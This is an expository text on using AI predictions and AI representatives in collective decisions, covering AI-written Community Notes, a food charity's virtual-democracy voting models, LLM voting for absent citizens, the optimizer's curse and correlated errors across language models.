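The first model's mistakes are easier to measure, because human volunteers can write notes on any post. Of the posts that had a helpful human note, 73.4 per cent were in the feed before the model filtered it, and 55.8 per cent remained afterwards. The model therefore discarded about a quarter of the posts in the feed that had a helpful human note. This is a substantial loss, although the model discarded 83 per cent of the posts overall.

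Another model predicts the outcome after people have begun rating the Community Writer's notes. It checks the ratings every minute, taking the raters' viewpoints into account, and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. It usually waits for five ratings but can act after three if its confidence is high. The ratings still come from people, but the model can delete a note well before it receives the ten ratings it needs.

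Deleting failing notes saves volunteers' time. The Community Writer received only 22 per cent of all ratings, and 29 per cent of those went to notes that reached helpful status, compared with 17 per cent for the best human writers. Part of this advantage comes from the deletion itself, which stops failing notes from collecting more ratings, so the difference isn't purely a measure of note quality.

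### Results from the live platform

Daily output of helpful notes, from people and AI combined, rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with supporting this growth. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but AI writers probably account for much of the growth, because 42 per cent of posts with a helpful note had only AI-written notes.

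Whether AI notes are better than human ones depends on the comparison. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0 per cent of AI notes reached helpful status between September 2025 and March 2026, against 8.9 per cent of human notes. Li and Bakker found the reverse, with 13.07 per cent of their AI writer's notes reaching that status against 18.02 per cent of human notes. The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. AI writers work on posts that users have flagged, while people can write about any post. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that their AI writer had also covered.

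Li and Bakker's AI writer also tended to submit notes late, because it had to wait for users to flag a post. Its notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and having fewer ratings lowers a note's score. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18), but the share reaching helpful status did not differ significantly.

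The same study analysed 108,169 individual ratings and found an advantage for AI notes across the political spectrum. On the scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. The small gain among right-leaning raters may matter most in a system that requires agreement between the two sides.

X has also tried involving people earlier, through *Collaborative Notes*, introduced in February 2026. X's Grok model drafts a note and revises it in response to people's ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the revisions helped, but only 1.8 per cent of these notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of other AI notes and 9.0 per cent of human ones. The median collaborative note had only five raters.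 These notes may also concern harder posts, since about three quarters of the posts had no other proposed note.

Unlike the second *Supernotes* experiment, these field results don't isolate what prediction adds. They do show a risk in selecting for predicted approval, because raters can reject accurate notes. DiResta's bot won approval for notes on harmless subjects such as the causes of body odour, while raters reacted very negatively to notes explaining that COVID vaccines are safe. X's quotas already reward writers for choosing easier subjects, because a writer whose success rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent can submit 500 notes a day instead of 50. A filter that predicts ratings accurately would favour the same subjects, and could remove a vaccine note before anyone rated it. The Community Writer partly offsets this by relaxing its main filter where users show more demand for a note.

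## Casting votes for stakeholders and absent citizens

An *AI representative* votes or argues on behalf of a particular person who has a claim to take part in the decision, whereas the raters in a simulated jury are largely interchangeable. People may be absent because they don't want to vote, but often it's because there are too many decisions. A food charity, for example, might have to find recipients for a hundred donations in a day, which is more than its volunteers can vote on.

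In *virtual democracy*, people compare pairs of invented cases, and a program learns a model of each person's preferences from the answers. The models then vote on every new case, and a voting rule combines their votes. Virtual democracy doesn't need a language model. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that the method is named for the models, which act as virtual voters in place of the real voters, whom it would be ideal to consult each time.

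### A food charity's stakeholders

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Volunteers drive the food there, and employees called dispatchers choose the recipients. On a busy day, a dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often choose a convenient recipient or one they remember from a recent delivery, and 20 per cent of the recipients were getting 70 per cent of the donations. Choosing the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but many donors are in wealthier areas, so it can leave out the places with the greatest need.

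For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year building a model for each of 23 stakeholders: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Participants chose which of two invented recipients should get a donation, based on the travel time, the number of clients, the area's poverty, income and access to fresh food, and how recently and how often each recipient had received donations. Everyone made 40 to 50 comparisons in the first session, and 13 participants later made another 50 to 100.

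The program learned how much weight each person gave to each fact. If $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the facts about recipient *x*, scaled from 0 to 1, person *i*'s score for that recipient is

$$\mu_i(x)=\beta_{i1}x_1+\beta_{i2}x_2+\dots+\beta_{ik}x_k$$

The weights $\beta$ are specific to that person. The method assumes that people's feelings about a recipient vary randomly around this score, so they sometimes choose the recipient with the lower score. As in the Habermas Machine's reward model, the chance that person *i* prefers *x* to *y* depends on the difference between the two scores. With the usual scaling it is $\Phi(\mu_i(x)-\mu_i(y))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a recipient who scores half a point higher has a 69 per cent chance of being preferred.

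Suppose Pat's weights are −1 for travel time and 2 for poverty, and Quinn's are −2 and 1.

| | Travel time | Poverty | Pat's score | Quinn's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Distant pantry | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

Pat's model votes for the distant pantry and Quinn's votes for the nearby one. Pat and Quinn both care about poverty and driving time, but they disagree about how much farther to drive for a needier recipient, which is what the charity wanted to settle.

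Participants could also write a rule by hand, giving points to each factor. Fifteen people finished all the sessions and compared their two models, with the names hidden. Ten chose the model learned from their comparisons, and five chose the rule they had written. The other eight had dropped out because their jobs or schedules changed, but the system kept using their learned models to vote.

For each donation, every model ranks all the available recipients. The *Borda rule* then gives each recipient one point for every recipient ranked below it, and adds up the points from all the models. The researchers chose this rule partly because it is robust to errors in the predicted rankings.

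The models' votes did not count equally. All but one of the participants who discussed the question thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and on average they gave 46 per cent of the vote to the charity's employees, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. If each group's share is divided evenly among its members, an employee's model has about 15 per cent of the vote and a recipient's model 3 per cent. The three employees who already oversaw these decisions therefore kept almost half the vote. Other stakeholders wanted this because the employees knew the whole operation, but the system shares power less widely than one might expect with 23 voters.

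A dispatcher sees the twelve highest-ranked recipients, along with how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice. Almost all participants liked this arrangement. One employee pointed out that a dispatcher may know that people at a certain place love peaches and make peach pies.

### How closely the models matched their owners

Kahng and colleagues put the project's accuracy at about 90 per cent. Lee and colleagues report lower figures for individuals. They asked participants to make 50 new comparisons and counted how often each model gave the same answer. For the 14 people with results, the learned models matched 56 to 94 per cent of the answers, averaging 83 per cent. The handwritten rules averaged 78 per cent. Using the better of the two models for each person would have raised the average only to 86 per cent.

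These figures come from randomly generated pairs, many of which are probably easy because one recipient is much poorer or much closer than the other. In practice, the models have to pick twelve recipients from hundreds, and the best candidates are likely to have similar scores. The models will probably make more mistakes when comparing these candidates, although each mistake should matter less to a person who finds the options nearly equal.

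A person's answers also may not be the right thing to match. When one employee compared pairs, she gave the most weight to practical matters such as travel time, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. The rule she wrote favoured income and poverty instead. She chose the model learned from her comparisons as the more realistic. For a man from a recipient organisation, the learned model matched 90 per cent of his answers and his handwritten rule matched 76 per cent. He still chose the rule, because he trusted the principles he had thought through more than his case-by-case answers.

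### What the votes changed

Lee and colleagues tested the system by replaying 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and comparing its top choices with the dispatchers' decisions. In the table below, the Gini index measures inequality from 0, when every recipient gets the same number of donations, to 100, when one recipient gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Models' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
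| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models' votes sent more food to poorer areas and shortened the typical drive. They also made the distribution more equal, but that alone is not impressive, since choosing recipients at random, without regard to need, gave a Gini index of 32.

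The researchers expected a trade-off between equity and driving, but the models improved both. The most likely explanation is that the dispatchers' habits left a lot of room for improvement. If so, a much simpler system might have done as well. The participants all favoured poorer areas with worse access to food, and every stakeholder group ranked distance among its top three factors. A single formula combining these factors might match the result without voting, but the study didn't test one.

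A replay also leaves out some of what makes a dispatcher's job difficult. The researchers excluded recipients that were closed or didn't handle the type of food on offer, but in the simulation recipients never refuse a donation and volunteers always show up. Some of the long drives in the real records may have happened because a closer recipient refused the donation.

In interviews, all the participants said that the charity's openness and its inclusion of several groups made both the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy. This is good evidence that they valued the process, but not that the models caused the improvement, because there was no comparison group and the participants had worked with the researchers for up to a year. One donor thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. A volunteer also called it fair, but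 she trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food.

The people who eat the food took no part, and nobody asked them what a fair distribution would be. The researchers gave practical reasons, including that these clients generally don't know how the rescue service works and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations were supposed to represent the clients' interests. But if the models' votes send food to the wrong place, the clients go without it.

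The models did correct at least one of the employees' assumptions, that volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models varied, and some gave recipients' needs equal weight. One employee wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from the people who complained. Without the models, the charity would have kept relying on its staff's guesses about what volunteers wanted.

### From 23 voters to 1.3 million

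The food-rescue project built on a system that applied the same idea to far more people, with less data on each. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The data contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each, while the researchers suggest collecting a few dozen per voter. Fourteen answers are very little for learning how one visitor weighs the number of victims against their age, gender, health and species.

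A car about to crash can't consult 1.3 million models, so the system combines them in advance into one model of society's preferences and uses that in an emergency. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for the kind of model they use, most common voting rules then choose the option with the highest score in the combined model. A designer therefore doesn't have to choose a voting rule, but the "vote" amounts to looking up one score. Each Moral Machine visitor's opinion becomes a tiny part of an average, whereas a volunteer at the food charity could find her own model and see how it ranked a recipient.

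Keeping the voters separate doesn't guarantee that a minority has any influence. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if 51 per cent of voters always agree and the most popular option always wins, they always get their way. The researchers study rules that keep track of earlier decisions, so that if 20 per cent of voters always agree, those voters approve of at least about 20 per cent of the outcomes.

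To test these rules on Moral Machine data, they trained one model for each country and let the models vote on new dilemmas. Where countries' preferences weren't already similar, the proportional rules shared satisfaction much more evenly than a single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country. The evidence is preliminary, and because each voter in the experiment is a whole country, a person who disagrees with most of her compatriots still has no representative.

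### Predicting Brazilians' policy choices

In an election, citizens choose between bundles of policies, and few people like everything in a bundle. Supporters of *augmented democracy* would give each citizen a software agent that can express a preference on individual policies, since nobody has time to study them all. Having one AI politician for everyone is a different idea, and it has not done well with voters. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) report in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* that an "AI Mayor" in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

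Their own study uses data from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site listed 67 proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and repeatedly asked visitors which of two they preferred. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people, about 33 each.

The researchers fine-tuned six LLMs on half of the participants and tested them on the other half. Each prompt gave a person's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, followed by two proposals. The models had no other information about the people in the test, so two people with the same description would get the same predictions, even if they disagreed. A food-rescue model, by contrast, learns from its owner's answers.

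Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, predicted 76.7 per cent of the choices correctly, compared with 70.4 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 69.4 for Mistral and 69.3 for Falcon. BERT, an older and smaller language model, scored 50.8 per cent, about as good as flipping a coin. The six LLMs date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers couldn't yet fine-tune GPT-4 or Claude 3. Newer models might do better, but a short description of a person gives any model only limited information about them.

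Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a party-line rule, which predicts that left-wing people always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. They made four comparisons for each model, separating participants by politics and proposals by source. The LLMs were more accurate in 21 of the 24 comparisons. On proposals from Lula's programme, they predicted left-wing participants' choices correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for the party-line rule. The rule was more accurate in the other three comparisons, which all involved left-wing participants and Bolsonaro's proposals. The models also correctly predicted 65 to 77 per cent of the choices between two proposals from the same candidate, for which the party-line rule can't make a prediction.

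The models have clearly learned more than party loyalty, but part of their accuracy could come from predicting what nearly everybody likes, as with the Habermas Machine's reward model. The main results don't compare the models with a program that always picks the more popular proposal. That comparison seems worth making because the models' estimates of the whole group's preferences hardly changed when the researchers varied which personal details they provided.

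Those group estimates are the study's strongest result. The researchers measured a proposal's popularity by the share of its comparisons it won. The answers of a random 5 per cent of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 per cent of the variation in popularity among all 267. Adding LLM predictions for some of the missing people raised this to about 75 per cent. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, adding predictions raised the figure by 7 to 10 percentage points. A government could use such estimates to learn which proposals are popular even if the model is often wrong about particular citizens, but those errors matter more to someone who has handed over her vote.

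The errors also differed between groups. All six LLMs predicted the choices of left-wing participants better than those of conservatives and centrists, and they did better for college-educated participants than for people without a degree. Three were slightly better at predicting younger people. The researchers had trained the models for this test on equal numbers from each political side, so the shortage of conservatives in the original data can't fully explain the gaps.

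A more basic fault was that some predictions depended on which proposal came first in the prompt. In some cases, a model gave the same answer in both orders less than 70 per cent of the time. Gudiño and colleagues conclude that LLMs are not ready to run a full system of augmented democracy.

More information about each person should help, and the researchers found larger gains when they gave the model some of a participant's earlier choices. Politicians leave many such choices on record. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), Gudiño-Rosero builds models of Swiss lawmakers from their legislative records and combines them to represent their parties. Citizens who rarely vote leave no comparable record, so the people who would gain most from a representative may be the hardest to model.

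### Ballots for people who stay away

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects a city should pay for. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Korecki and colleagues, 2024) compared the ballots of GPT-4 and Llama 2, both from 2023, with those of people in an experiment based on Zurich's participatory budget. The models' votes changed with the voting method and the order in which projects were listed. They also varied less than the human votes, although giving the models different personas reduced some biases. If a thousand residents have different tastes but the models voting for them mostly favour the same few projects, those projects will look much more popular than they are.

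*Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) studied AI votes for people who abstain, using models of the same period. It found that LLMs were less consistent on complex ballots than on simple ones, but that a fair way of combining ballots limited the effect of this inconsistency. One such method, *equal shares*, divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. With this method, AI votes helped to recover outcomes that represented the abstainers.

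Under equal shares, an AI representative's mistakes harm the people who voted as well as the absent resident it represents. Suppose a town of 100 residents has 100,000 euros to spend, and only 50 people vote. Each voter controls 2,000 euros. If AI representatives vote for the other 50, everyone's share falls to 1,000 euros, so those who voted lose half of their influence. This is fair if the representatives predict the absent residents' preferences well, because those residents had an equal claim to the money. If the predictions are poor, the voters still lose that influence, but the absent residents gain little because the representatives spend their shares on things they don't want.

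Absence does more harm when a group makes many decisions and tries to be fair to its members over time. *Artificial Delegates* (2025) adds models of absent voters to a simulated series of votes and finds that the models restore much of the influence those voters had lost.

For example, ten people might make 20 decisions under a proportional rule of the kind Chandak and colleagues study. If six of them always want one thing and four always want another, the four should get their way at least 8 times.

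| Who votes | Smaller group's share of the votes | Decisions it is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4 of 10 | 8 |
| Two members of the smaller group stay away | 2 of 8 | 5 |
| Accurate delegates vote for those two | 4 of 10 | 8 |
| The delegates wrongly vote with the majority | 2 of 10 | 4 |

Accurate delegates recover everything the group lost, but delegates that vote like the majority leave the group worse off than if nobody had voted for the two absentees. This is a realistic danger, because a model with little information about someone will tend to predict what most people want.

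The researchers choose the formula that determines the simulated voters' preferences. The results can therefore show that delegates help if preferences follow a pattern that a model can learn, and how the benefit changes with turnout or the voting rule, but not that real citizens' preferences follow such a pattern or that people who stay away resemble those who vote. The second assumption is also a problem for tests on real data, because all of the Brazilians in the test half had visited the website and answered its questions. The accuracy figures therefore describe participants whom the researchers treated as absent, not people who stayed away.

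### Checking a representative

People can reduce some of these errors if they can see what their representative is doing. Habermolt (2026) lets them inspect and correct their AI representative. The food-rescue project did this more slowly. A researcher went through each participant's models with them and discussed every case where a model disagreed with the participant or with the other model. This took 60 to 90 minutes per person, and eight of the 23 stakeholders never reached this step. A correction tool has the same weakness, because it helps only people who find time to use it, and lack of time is one of the main reasons for having a representative.

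Another proposal would have AI representatives vote on behalf of shareholders. Many people own shares through a fund, whose managers usually cast the votes. The AI representative would then replace the managers' judgement rather than supply a missing vote, so its designers would have to show that it reflects investors' wishes better than the managers do.

Whatever the setting, a representative needs a standard of success. Jarrett and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose comparing outcomes: a representative succeeds if the group reaches the same decision as it would have reached with the person taking part. If $F$ is the procedure that turns everyone's contributions into a decision, $b_i$ is what person *i* would have contributed and $\hat b_i$ is what the representative contributes, the test is

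$$F(b_1,\dots,\hat b_i,\dots,b_n)=F(b_1,\dots,b_i,\dots,b_n)$$

The researchers fine-tuned LLMs to represent people in discussions aimed at finding consensus. Such a test suits this use because two people can make the same point in different words, and a representative shouldn't fail over wording if the group reaches the same outcome.

The test can be too easy for ordinary votes. In an election with thousands of voters, one ballot almost never changes the result, so a representative that votes at random would nearly always pass. Representatives that each pass when tested alone can also change the result when used together. Suppose five people choose between two parks, and four prefer the north park. If one of those four has a representative that wrongly votes for the south park, the north park still wins by 3 to 2. If two of them do, the south park wins. A useful version of the test would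 replace as many people at once as the finished system would, and include plenty of close decisions.

### An imperfect vote or none

The best argument for AI representatives is that absent people often have no influence. An accuracy of 77 per cent looks poor compared with a person's own considered vote, but it may look quite good compared with no vote. In a choice between two options, a representative that is right with probability *p* adds on average $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ net votes to the side its owner prefers. At 77 per cent accuracy this is 0.54, so the representative is worth about half a real vote. At 50 per cent it adds nothing on average, and below that it adds votes to the other side.

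This calculation covers only one person, however, and a vote is a contest between people. Suppose 100 absent left-wing citizens want a new tram line and 100 absent conservatives don't. The representatives are right about the left-wing citizens 80 per cent of the time and about the conservatives 65 per cent of the time.

| | Votes for the tram | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing citizens' representatives | 80 | 20 |
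| Conservatives' representatives | 35 | 65 |
| Total | 115 | 85 |

Every representative is better than a coin flip, so each citizen would be right to want one if nothing changed for anyone else. But the two sides are the same size, and the AI votes give the tram a lead of 30. If all 200 had stayed at home without representatives, neither side would have gained, so the conservatives would have been better off with no AI votes.

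The accuracy figures here are invented, but all six models in the Brazilian study had a gap in this direction. Higher average accuracy wouldn't necessarily remove the tram's lead, because the lead depends on the difference in accuracy between the groups. If the representatives were right about 95 per cent of the left-wing citizens and 80 per cent of the conservatives, the tram would still lead by 30.

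The comparison with no vote also assumes that absent people would otherwise have no influence, which isn't always true. The charity's volunteers didn't vote on donations before the project, but they could decline a long drive, and dispatchers tried to take their wishes into account. Some people abstain in protest, or because they are content with whatever their neighbours decide. A representative that votes for them replaces their choice not to vote, even if it correctly predicts which option they would have picked.

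## How errors in predicted judgements change the decision

In the tram example, the AI votes favoured one side because the representatives made more mistakes about the other. Even errors that favour nobody cause a predictable problem when a system picks the option with the highest predicted score.

### Why the winning option disappoints

Suppose a model rates six restaurants for a group. Each restaurant's true score is how satisfied the members would be with it, and the model's prediction is that score plus an error. For simplicity, assume the true scores and errors are all independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is unbiased because its overestimates and underestimates balance out on average.

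The group goes to the restaurant with the highest predicted score. A restaurant can come top because it is good or because the model overestimated it, so the winner's error is usually positive. If the true scores of the six restaurants are standard normal, the best restaurant has an expected true score of 1.27. Each prediction adds an independent standard normal error, so the predictions have variance 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt 2$, and the highest averages $\sqrt 2\times 1.27\approx 1.79$. True scores and errors contribute equally to that spread, so on average half of the winner's 1.79 is error, and its expected true score is 0.90.

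The model is still useful. A random choice would score 0 on average and a choice based on perfect judgements would score 1.27, and the model achieves about 71 per cent of that possible gain. But reporting the predicted score as the group's satisfaction would overstate it by a factor of two.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. If three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, even though no choice could be wrong. The average gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. When the true values are one point apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time, but the gap is still 0.54. That figure comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced the original 0.22.

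Adding candidates improves the choice but also makes the prediction overstate the winner's score by more. With 100 candidates, the number that *Supernotes* generated for each post, the same assumptions give the winner an average predicted score of 3.55 and an average true score of 1.77. The overstatement is double what it is with six candidates.

That improvement depends on the errors being random. If a model consistently overrates some kind of option, a longer list is more likely to contain one. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, noticed that language models tend to predict higher agreement with short, generic statements. A system that picked the highest prediction from enough drafts would therefore drift towards bland ones. Their system also scores how many of a person's specific points a statement includes, and subtracts up to one point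 from the predicted agreement for leaving them out. This corrects that bias, but picking the highest prediction will still favour statements that are overrated because of any others.

Using the same predictions to choose the winner and to measure its success also makes a system look better than it is. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o write consensus statements for 1,000 random groups of four people and predict each member's rating. They scored each statement by the predicted rating of the least satisfied member, and compared it with the four statements the members had written. A single generated statement beat all four in 61 per cent of cases, and the best of four generated statements did so in 79 per cent. Some of that increase is probably real, but some must come from choosing statements whose ratings GPT-4o had overestimated. For this reason, Boehmer and colleagues used a different predictor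 to evaluate their later system.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by moving it towards the value one would have expected before seeing it. In the restaurant example, this halves every prediction, which gives the correct 0.90 for the winner and leaves the choice unchanged. The adjustment can change the choice if the model is more reliable about some options than others. Suppose it predicts 2.0 for restaurant X, with an error variance of 3, and 1.2 for restaurant Y, with an error variance of 0.5. If the true scores have a variance of 1, the right multiplier is 1/(1 + error variance). X falls to 0.5 and Y to 0.8, so the group should go to Y.

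A designer can't do this without knowing how large the errors are, and measuring them takes human ratings. The spread of true scores is easier to obtain, because a hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate it from the data. Smith and Winkler use such an analysis, as the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that a related method reduced the bias more than existing methods, in simulations and in real use at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

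### Why asking again helps so little

Another way to reduce errors is to average several predictions, as the restaurant system does with its five assessments. Suppose there are *m* predictions, each with an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)r\sigma^2}{m^2}=\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{m}\right)$$

The first term in the numerator adds up the *m* separate variances, and the second adds up the covariances between pairs of errors. As *m* grows, $(1-r)/m$ approaches zero but *r* remains. With five predictions and a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls to 0.68 of its original size, compared with 0.20 if the errors were independent.

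The next table applies this to the choice among six restaurants.

| What the system uses | Error variance | Winner's average prediction | Winner's average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 1.00 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| Average of five, correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.64 | 0.98 |
| Average of very many, correlation 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Average of five, independent | 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
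| Perfect predictions | 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

If the errors are correlated, four extra assessments raise the true score by only 0.08, and thousands more would add another 0.02. When one model makes all the predictions, *r* is the share of the error variance that comes from mistakes the model repeats every time.

Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. At that correlation, averaging five models' ratings would leave 72 per cent of a single model's error variance.

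This figure probably overstates how much the models' own mistakes overlap. Kim and colleagues calculated each error by subtracting the human rating from the model's, so if the human rater scored one CV unusually harshly, every model's rating of it appears too high. The same would happen in any test of fairness ratings that relied on one person's opinion.

The same tendency appears on questions with a correct answer, which avoid that problem. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first set and 42 per cent on the second, compared with 33 and 13 per cent expected from guessing. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled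 for those similarities, so replacing every model with a more accurate one could make the errors smaller and more alike.

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had been guessing, about 23 per cent of them would have chosen the most common wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100 per cent across the questions.

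*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, and the study concludes that the models collectively know the answers. That is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 blind guessers would do about as well if each question had four options.

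These questions test knowledge, whereas a stand-in judge predicts opinions, so the percentages may not apply to it. For a single model, the evidence is more about variety than error. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wu and others in which one model's code varied less than the code it had learned from, and changing the prompt or the randomness settings didn't fix this. If a model's repeated answers hardly differ, averaging them removes little error.

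### When many groups rely on one model

Shared errors can also concentrate harm on the same people, even when the average error rate stays the same. Suppose a model makes a bad decision for a member 20 per cent of the time on average, and each person belongs to ten groups that use it. If the errors are independent, most people get a few bad decisions and almost nobody gets ten. But if the model fails only for the one person in five who has a certain trait, such as writing in non-standard English, those people get a bad decision from all ten groups and everyone else gets none.

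Researchers call the use of one model by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*. Kim and colleagues simulated it with firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same ranking, 75 per cent would get none.

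Even perfect judges would agree that some applicants don't suit the job, so a rise in exclusion is harmful only to the extent that the models are wrong. The researchers also cite an argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who get several offers can choose the job they like best. That benefit doesn't obviously extend to group decisions, because a diner whose dislikes the model ignores gains nothing from being outvoted in several groups.

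### High accuracy and the wrong winner

Prediction errors can do harm even when they are concentrated in a single group. Suppose a town of 100 residents decides by majority vote whether to run a night bus, and a model predicts each resident's vote. All 20 night workers want the bus, along with 35 of the 80 day workers.

| | Residents | Want the bus | Predicted to want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day workers | 80 | 35 | 35 |
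| Night workers | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 44 |

The model is wrong about four of the day workers, but two of these errors favour the bus and two count against it, so the predicted total for day workers is correct. It is also wrong about 11 night workers, and all of those errors count against the bus. The model is 85 per cent accurate overall, but the bus loses by 56 to 44 when it should have won by 55 to 45.

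If the model had been wrong about 15 per cent of supporters and 15 per cent of opponents, the bus would have received about 53 or 54 votes and won. As with the tram, higher accuracy wouldn't necessarily help. If the model were right about 14 of the night workers instead of nine, its accuracy would be 90 per cent, but the bus would still lose by 51 to 49.

A model can make these errors even if its training data contains no hostility to night workers. About 44 per cent of day workers want the bus, so a model with no information about people's working hours would predict support from about nine of the 20 night workers. Together these errors reverse the vote, although no single one matters much, whereas in the statement example overestimating one person's score was enough to remove a dissenter's protection.

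### When errors cancel

Some errors don't change the decision, such as the ratings that were all one point too low in the restaurant example. Independent errors about voters tend to cancel as the number of voters grows, but how well they cancel depends on the voting rule.

Kahng and colleagues looked for voting rules that would usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true ones. They assume that each voter has a true ranking and that the prediction randomly distorts it. The probability of a prediction that puts *d* pairs of options in the wrong order is proportional to $\varphi^d$, where $\varphi$ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for a more accurate model. With three options and $\varphi=0.5$, the model predicts the correct ranking 38 per cent of the time, each of the two rankings with one pair reversed 19 per cent of the time, and the exact reverse of the true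 ranking about 5 per cent of the time.

Under this assumption, Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda rule, which the food-rescue system uses, is robust to prediction errors. If one option's average Borda score is far enough ahead of another's, the probability that the predictions reverse their order falls exponentially with the number of voters. The necessary lead depends on the model's accuracy. They also prove that for any rule based on pairwise majorities, there are cases with clear margins in which prediction errors will probably reverse the order of two options. These rules include the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses.

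Prediction errors can change which draft wins a majority vote, even when the errors are independent. Suppose 100 people rank ten drafts of a statement. Of these, 60 rank draft A first and draft B second, and the other 40 rank B first and A last, so A beats B by 60 to 40. Suppose also that a language model orders two neighbouring drafts correctly 70 per cent of the time and almost never confuses a person's first choice with their last. It will predict that 42 of A's supporters prefer A, and that the other 18 and all 40 of B's supporters prefer B, so B wins by 58 to 42. The errors fall almost entirely on A's supporters, because only they rank the two drafts next to each other.

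The Borda rule chooses B with both the true and the predicted rankings. With the true rankings, B gets 840 points and A gets 540, because 40 people put A last. This robustness to prediction errors doesn't prove that B should win. Someone who believes that the first choice of 60 people out of 100 should prevail will think the Borda rule is wrong in both cases.

Other ways of measuring performance also give the Borda rule less of an advantage. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies how far a rule's choice can fall short of the option with the highest total satisfaction when people vote partly at random. It proves the same upper limit on this shortfall for the Borda rule and for Copeland's method, one of the pairwise-majority rules. In the simulations of *A knapsack for collective decision-making* (2024), where groups of stakeholders misjudge the value of projects,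 the Borda rule's results worsened least when the errors were four times as large. With the smaller errors, however, it did worst of all the methods in one set of conditions. Because the rule ignores how strongly people feel, it limits how far one badly mistaken score can move the result, but it also loses information that is valuable when the scores are accurate.

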